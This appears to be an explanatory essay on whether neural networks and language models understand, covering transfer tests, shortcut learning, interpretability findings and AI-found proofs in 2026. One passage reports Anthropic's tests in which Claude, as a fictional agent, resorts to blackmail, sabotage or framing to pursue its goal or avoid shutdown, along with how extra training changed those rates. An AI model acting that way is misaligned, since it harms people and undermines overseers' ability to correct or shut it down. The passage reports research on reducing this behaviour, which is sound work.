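A language model passes each token through its layers once, which limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence. Writing out an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the result becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model that writes 100 tokens before it answers has gone through its layers 100 more times.

Reasoning models seem to benefit from these extra passes rather than from deeper processing within each pass. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compared ordinary Qwen models with versions trained to write long solutions. By one measure, the main computation on school arithmetic ended around layer 46 in the ordinary 64-layer model and around layer 42 in its reasoning version. On competition problems, it ended around layer 46 in both. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that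 some of their measures are unstable.

Another way to get more steps is to run the same layers repeatedly. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites evidence that many reasoning problems need more depth rather than more parameters, and that such "looped" models can add depth without adding parameters. But repeating the layers too many times can make a network worse. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) describes this as a known failure called overthinking. *Looped Transformers* (2026) cautions that the best-controlled comparison of reasoning steps and repetitions used an artificial task, so it doesn't establish the same benefit for ordinary language.

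More steps help when a model has the right method but can't finish it in one pass, and they help less when it starts from the wrong method, as o1 did with the altered chameleon puzzle.

### Changing the data instead

Varied training data changes how much each rule helps the model. Suppose engineers scramble feature A in half of the training examples for the two-feature model, so that it matches the label 70% of the time. A still leads at the first step, by 1.8 to 0.5, but B overtakes it after about 20 steps instead of 100. For B to lead from the first step, A would have to match the label less than about 56% of the time.

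Larger systems, such as the ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures and the reading system trained on more varied added sentences, have improved in the same way with no change in depth. But the variation has to break the coincidence that the shortcut relies on. In CoinRun it didn't, because the coin stayed at the end of every level.

Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving. In one set of tests, Claude acts as an agent in a fictional organisation and can pursue its goal or avoid being shut down through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of extra training and measured how often it still misbehaved.

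| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar situations, Claude behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on cases like the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits, although the dilemmas in its training data were always the user's and Claude only had to discuss them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5,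 whose training included no test-like cases.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. But the advice data differed from the test-like data in more than its setting, because Claude had also rewritten every answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training. So changing the setting was not enough by itself, and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal.

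Simply making ordinary safety exercises more varied, by adding descriptions of software tools and a wider range of instructions, also gave a small but significant improvement on the test, even though Claude never needed the tools. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of these methods carry over so well. They ran the experiments mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and caution that their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

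## Whether failing a transfer test shows a lack of understanding

Marcus's argument from transfer tests has this form:

1. A system that had the concept would pass the changed task.
2. This system fails the changed task.
3. Therefore it lacks the concept.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about the first premise, because a system can fail a transfer test for reasons unrelated to its concepts.

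It helps to ask how strong the evidence from a failure is. Suppose that before the test we think a system is as likely to have the concept as to lack it. Let $a$ be the chance that a system with the concept fails the test, and $b$ the chance that a system without it fails. After a failure, the probability that the system has the concept is

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If $a$ is 5% and $b$ is 90%, this probability falls from 50% to about 5%. If $a$ is 60%, it falls only to 40%. The Breakout agent with the stray rectangle resembles the first case, because an agent with a robust idea of a ball should hardly ever fail when a decoration appears. Replacing the right exam answer with "none of the above" is closer to the second, since competent students lose points too. A human baseline in effect estimates $a$, and the estimate is good only if people and machines fail for the same reasons.

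### Failures with other causes

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy collapsed. Malek and colleagues report in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* that critics pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution and that the researchers may have ignored limits on how much text the models could write. One of the critiques began as a joke, but Malek and colleagues consider some of its objections legitimate.

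Failing an unsolvable puzzle is not evidence of a lack of understanding, because every system fails it. In the formula, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the probability stays at 50%. A model may also fail a solvable puzzle because the answer is too long to write out. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of $n$ disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen, so a model that has to list every move may run out of space even if it knows the procedure.

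Rare errors also accumulate over a long solution. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99.9% of the time, it will solve the puzzle without an error in 77% of attempts with eight disks, 36% with ten and under 2% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a collapse in reasoning, even though the error rate per move is constant.

Malek and colleagues found something similar with tasks that grow more tedious without growing harder. One was to count how often certain words occur in a paragraph. With paragraphs of at least 150 words and five attempts at each task, GPT-4o always succeeded when counting one word, but only half the time with three words and 30% of the time with six. It obviously understood what counting a word involves. Tedium doesn't explain every failure, though. On some logic problems, the models looked for quick ways to rule out answers instead of working through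 the formulas, a shortcut that worked only on the smaller problems.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have long had to deal with the problem that someone can fail a test despite having the knowledge it is meant to measure. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim".

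Babies who drop their favourite toys may know that things fall and just have poor control of their hands. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers tried to teach one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it much more likely that the missing ability was language itself.

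Firestone argues that machines deserve the same treatment, and describes cases where it changed the result. People can't see the pixel changes that make a network label a cat as a dog, but this is partly because the human eye limits what they can see. When Elsayed and colleagues designed changes that had to fool networks fitted with a model of the human retina, the altered cats looked like dogs to people too, at least in brief glimpses. In another case, an apparently fundamental difference between human and network vision depended on how researchers chose the test images. People recognised objects from small patches of a photograph until the patch shrank past a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly collapsed. The accuracy of networks declined gradually, but researchers had chosen the patches by testing people. With patches chosen by testing networks, the networks showed the same sudden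 collapse.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner similarly argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics of deep learning examine the machine's score sceptically but seldom examine the human score they compare it with. He calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do. The HANS sentence pairs, for example, look easy, but crowdworkers got about a quarter of them wrong.

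Someone defending a model can blame any failure on an obstacle to performance rather than a lack of understanding. But this explanation predicts that the failure will shrink once the obstacle is removed, and we can test that. Retelling the trivial puzzles in a new setting raised the scores of all nine models, so they had more ability than their scores on the familiar wording showed. Assuring models that the altered problems contained no misprints barely helped, so mistaking the changes for misprints was a poor explanation for their failures.

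Firestone also gives an example of a failure that he thinks remains when the comparison is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge simple relations between shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Kim and colleagues concluded that feedforward networks, in which information flows only from input to output, have a fundamental problem with visual relations. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) questioned this kind of explanation in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, arguing from their own experiments on visual reasoning that feedback connections may not be necessary. The nine networks failed, but it is risky to infer from this that no feedforward network could learn the task.

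### What a pass would prove

A pass can't prove that a concept is present, but a series of passes does limit how often the system is likely to fail. Suppose a system passes $n$ randomly chosen variants of a task. The highest failure rate $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with this record is the one for which

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{or roughly} \quad q = \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and that bound applies only to variants of the kind we tried.

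In principle, a system could pass any finite test without understanding anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, recall the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary "Blockhead", which seems intelligent because it has memorised an enormous table of inputs and outputs. Real systems can do well on tests by using much simpler shortcuts. One network that identified skin cancers in photographs, cited in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, relied partly on whether the picture contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one.

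*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it. A model might explain that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then complete an ABAB poem with a word that doesn't rhyme. Few people who could give the explanation would make that mistake, so a teacher can safely infer that a student who defines the concept well understands it. The inference depends on how people tend to misunderstand things, so it fails for a system that misunderstands them differently.

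Firestone argues that an exam written for people can be unfair to a machine. Such an exam can also make a machine look more capable than it is, because it tests only for the mistakes that people make.

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. People rely heavily on concepts, which Mitchell and Krakauer call "the fundamental units of understanding in human cognition", while a language model may draw on statistical patterns too large for anyone to hold in mind. On this view, a failed transfer test can show that a model lacks the human kind of understanding without showing that it has none. But "another kind of understanding" can become a label for any success we can't explain. To avoid this, researchers have to say what the other kind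 consists of, and one way to find out is to look inside the network.

### A game board inside a network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs then change colour. A single move can flip discs all over the board, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show the colour of each disc.

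Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it the board or the rules. They left out every game with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still produced legal moves in those games. This was a fairly demanding transfer test, and the researchers wanted to know how the model passed it.

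They used probes, small separate programs that try to read a fact from a network's internal activity. The best probes identified whether a square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%. But simple probes had failed, so a sceptic could say that the board was present only in the sense that a powerful enough probe could reconstruct it.

Nanda and colleagues then found that simple probes work if they look for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". A simple, or linear, probe calculates a single weighted sum of the network's activity $x$,

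$$w \cdot x + b,$$

and answers yes if the result is positive. That leaves very little room for the probe to do the work itself. Both teams also changed the activity that represented a disc, and the model switched to moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model must therefore have been using its representation of the board to choose moves.

Beckmann and Queloz regard this as a clear case of a model that tracks the state of a small world. They also report that Othello-GPT seemed to rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it switched to simpler rules because few moves were left. So even a network that represents its world accurately may stop using that representation when simpler rules are enough.

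Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a less flattering result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network on the orbits of planets, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very well. They then adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets. If it had acquired Newton's law, by which the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them,

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

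this should have been an easy step. But the forces it predicted did not follow the law.

Both results make sense if a network learns only as much structure as helps with its training task. It is hard to produce legal Othello moves without keeping track of the board, but it is possible to describe the orbits of the planets accurately without knowing what explains them, as Johannes Kepler did decades before Newton. The orbit network had learned something real about planets, but someone who tested it only on new orbits would have overestimated how much.

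### Addition on a clock

The clearest case of a network finding a general principle comes from a very simple task. Nanda and colleagues trained a single-layer network to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The network soon memorised the part of the addition table it was trained on, but for a long time it failed on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

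Inside the network, the researchers found a method that nobody had put there. It treats each number as an angle, adds the angles of $a$ and $b$, and then gives every possible answer $c$ a score that is, in essence,

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer. With $k = 1$ alone, the neighbouring answer would score 0.998, too close to 1 to distinguish the two reliably. With $k = 40$, for example, the neighbour would score −0.61, but some wrong answers further away would score nearly 1. The network combines five values of $k$, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

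The network shifted from memorising to calculating only when the training procedure penalised large connection strengths, which meant that keeping a big table of remembered sums incurred a large penalty. It scored 100% on its training data both before and after the shift, so only unseen sums could reveal the difference, and in this case the test results matched the mechanism.

But if the modulus changed from 113 to 114, this network would fail, even though it contains a general method for all 12,769 sums in its table. It divides its circles into 113 steps and has no way to change them, whereas a person who had learned the rule from a teacher would adapt easily. A network that had memorised the table would fail too, so we can't tell from the failure alone whether a network memorised the table or worked out the principle behind it.

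Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we shouldn't ask whether language models as a class understand. They distinguish three levels and ask which of them a model uses for a given task:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they raised it to ten times its normal maximum, the model declared that it was the bridge.
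- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects things to facts about them and, in cases like Othello, keeps those facts up to date.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many memorised facts with one procedure that produces them all, as in the clock arithmetic.

They stress that these mechanisms exist alongside cruder ones in the same model. This fits the transfer test results better than a plain yes or no to whether the model understands. A model could have both a remembered solution to the chameleon puzzle and a working method for pairing off equal groups.

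One can object that this standard is too low. A pocket calculator also contains a compact procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that the network discovered its procedure by finding what many separate examples have in common, which is close to what philosophers often mean by understanding. But this answer works only if understanding is mainly a matter of connecting things in the right way. Some people think it also requires conscious experience or the ability to justify an answer, and these experiments show neither.

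### Marcus's remedy

Marcus wanted to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic systems, which apply explicit rules to variables. In the equation $f = ma$, for example, the letters can stand for any numbers, including ones that nobody has tried before. To illustrate how people learn an abstraction from a definition, Marcus uses the invented word "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Once you know the definition, you can immediately say whether you have any schmisters, without seeing thousands of labelled examples. He argued that networks are good at recognising things but have no natural way to learn such an abstraction from a definition.

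The idea met strong resistance. In an essay for Nautilus, Marcus recounts that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, compared reasoning with formal symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance that physicists once wrongly thought light needed to travel. Another founder, Yann LeCun, accused Marcus of hating deep learning, which Marcus denies. In the most substantial reply that Marcus reports, Tom Dietterich, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that nobody had proved any limits on what deep learning could do and that the methods were still changing. Marcus conceded both points but thought the failures observed so far were strong evidence of some limit.

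Dietterich's reply has held up. A language model in 2026 can apply the definition of a schmister, as anyone can check by asking it. But hybrid systems have also become common. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) says that symbolic tools are already central to the development of leading models, which use theorem provers, proof checkers and other solvers both in training and when they answer questions. It also cites hybrids that learned from short additions and then solved longer ones, or learned the Tower of Hanoi with few disks and then solved it with more. These are successful transfer tests, though on small and orderly problems.

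Adding symbolic rules to a network doesn't prevent shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, since the car stops either way and the rules are satisfied. This mistake would be dangerous in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people. In another example, a network has to read three handwritten digits and is given only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0. The rule is general, but the network has attached the wrong meaning to its symbols. Schema Networks avoided this problem in Breakout because the researchers supplied the object labels.

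### The proofs of 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released several hundred new mathematical results that one of its unreleased models had found. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, puts the number at 372, while Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) counts 722 articles. Among them was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of equations of the form

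$$x_i - x_j = b_{ij} \pmod p.$$

Under the conjecture, even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning there is almost certainly no efficient way to do it. Complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the problem since about 2009. On the night of the release, she told Aaronson, her husband, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". In this context, a code is a way of writing information so that a few checks can reveal errors. After studying the proof with colleagues for more than three weeks, she still described the construction as new, but by then she called it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a standard code.

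This is strong evidence against the idea that deep learning only produces superficial solutions. The model can't have remembered the proof, because none existed, and the proof can't merely look convincing, because Lean, a program that checks every logical step, accepted it. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried about 4,000 open problems and the model solved roughly a tenth of them, after about three hours of computing on each. A 10% success rate would be alarming on school arithmetic, but communities of mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for years.

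The day after the release, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that OpenAI had not explained its procedure. He wrote that the results might be a real step towards general intelligence, or they might come from a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not generalize beyond mathematics. When the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude in November, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called it "truly, genuinely amazing". But he pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months and had relied on Lean and its library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He compared the achievement to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do little else.

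The point about human guidance applies to the Riemann hypothesis but much less to OpenAI's results, if each came from a single three-hour attempt. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak for those results. According to Aaronson, the model was OpenAI's latest, which the company might soon offer to paying customers, and its results covered nearly every area of mathematics. In May, a language model trained for general reasoning had already beaten an eighty-year-old record set by Paul Erdős. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the model's construction was "totally different" from the known one, which used a square grid.

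Lean's role is harder to settle. If a model and a proof checker count as a hybrid, Marcus can claim the proofs as a success for his remedy. But a checker can only accept or reject what it receives. If a proof needs ten decisions with a hundred options each, there are $10^{20}$ possible combinations, too many for a checker to find the right one by testing random guesses. So the new code had to come from the model. Lean may well have helped train the model to have such ideas, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough for us to know how much.

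Marcus's doubt about generality is his strongest point. Mathematics is unusual in that a computer can check an answer easily and with certainty, so a model can practise on vast numbers of problems and discard its mistakes. Most medical or business decisions can't be checked this way. A few days before OpenAI's release, Idrissi (2026) wrote in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that even in mathematics, the models he used still needed considerable supervision. He has two or three other models look for errors in any promising argument before he reads it critically himself.

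The proofs also show that a model can find a result without explaining it well. Moshkovitz found the paper almost impossible to read without help from another AI model. The paper named earlier work without saying why that work could be used, and many of its citations were irrelevant. In a student's paper, this would suggest a poor grasp of the subject, but the proof is correct. This is the reverse of a Potemkin, in which a model explains a concept well but applies it wrongly. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not just theorems. By that standard, much of the work on the Unique Games Conjecture still had to be done after the proof was finished.

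Proving the conjecture doesn't show whether a model will notice that a familiar riddle has been changed so that its trick no longer applies, because an open problem has no well-known answer for the model to repeat by mistake. Different models failed the altered riddles in 2026, so we can't tell whether the same system can prove the conjecture and still fail the riddles.
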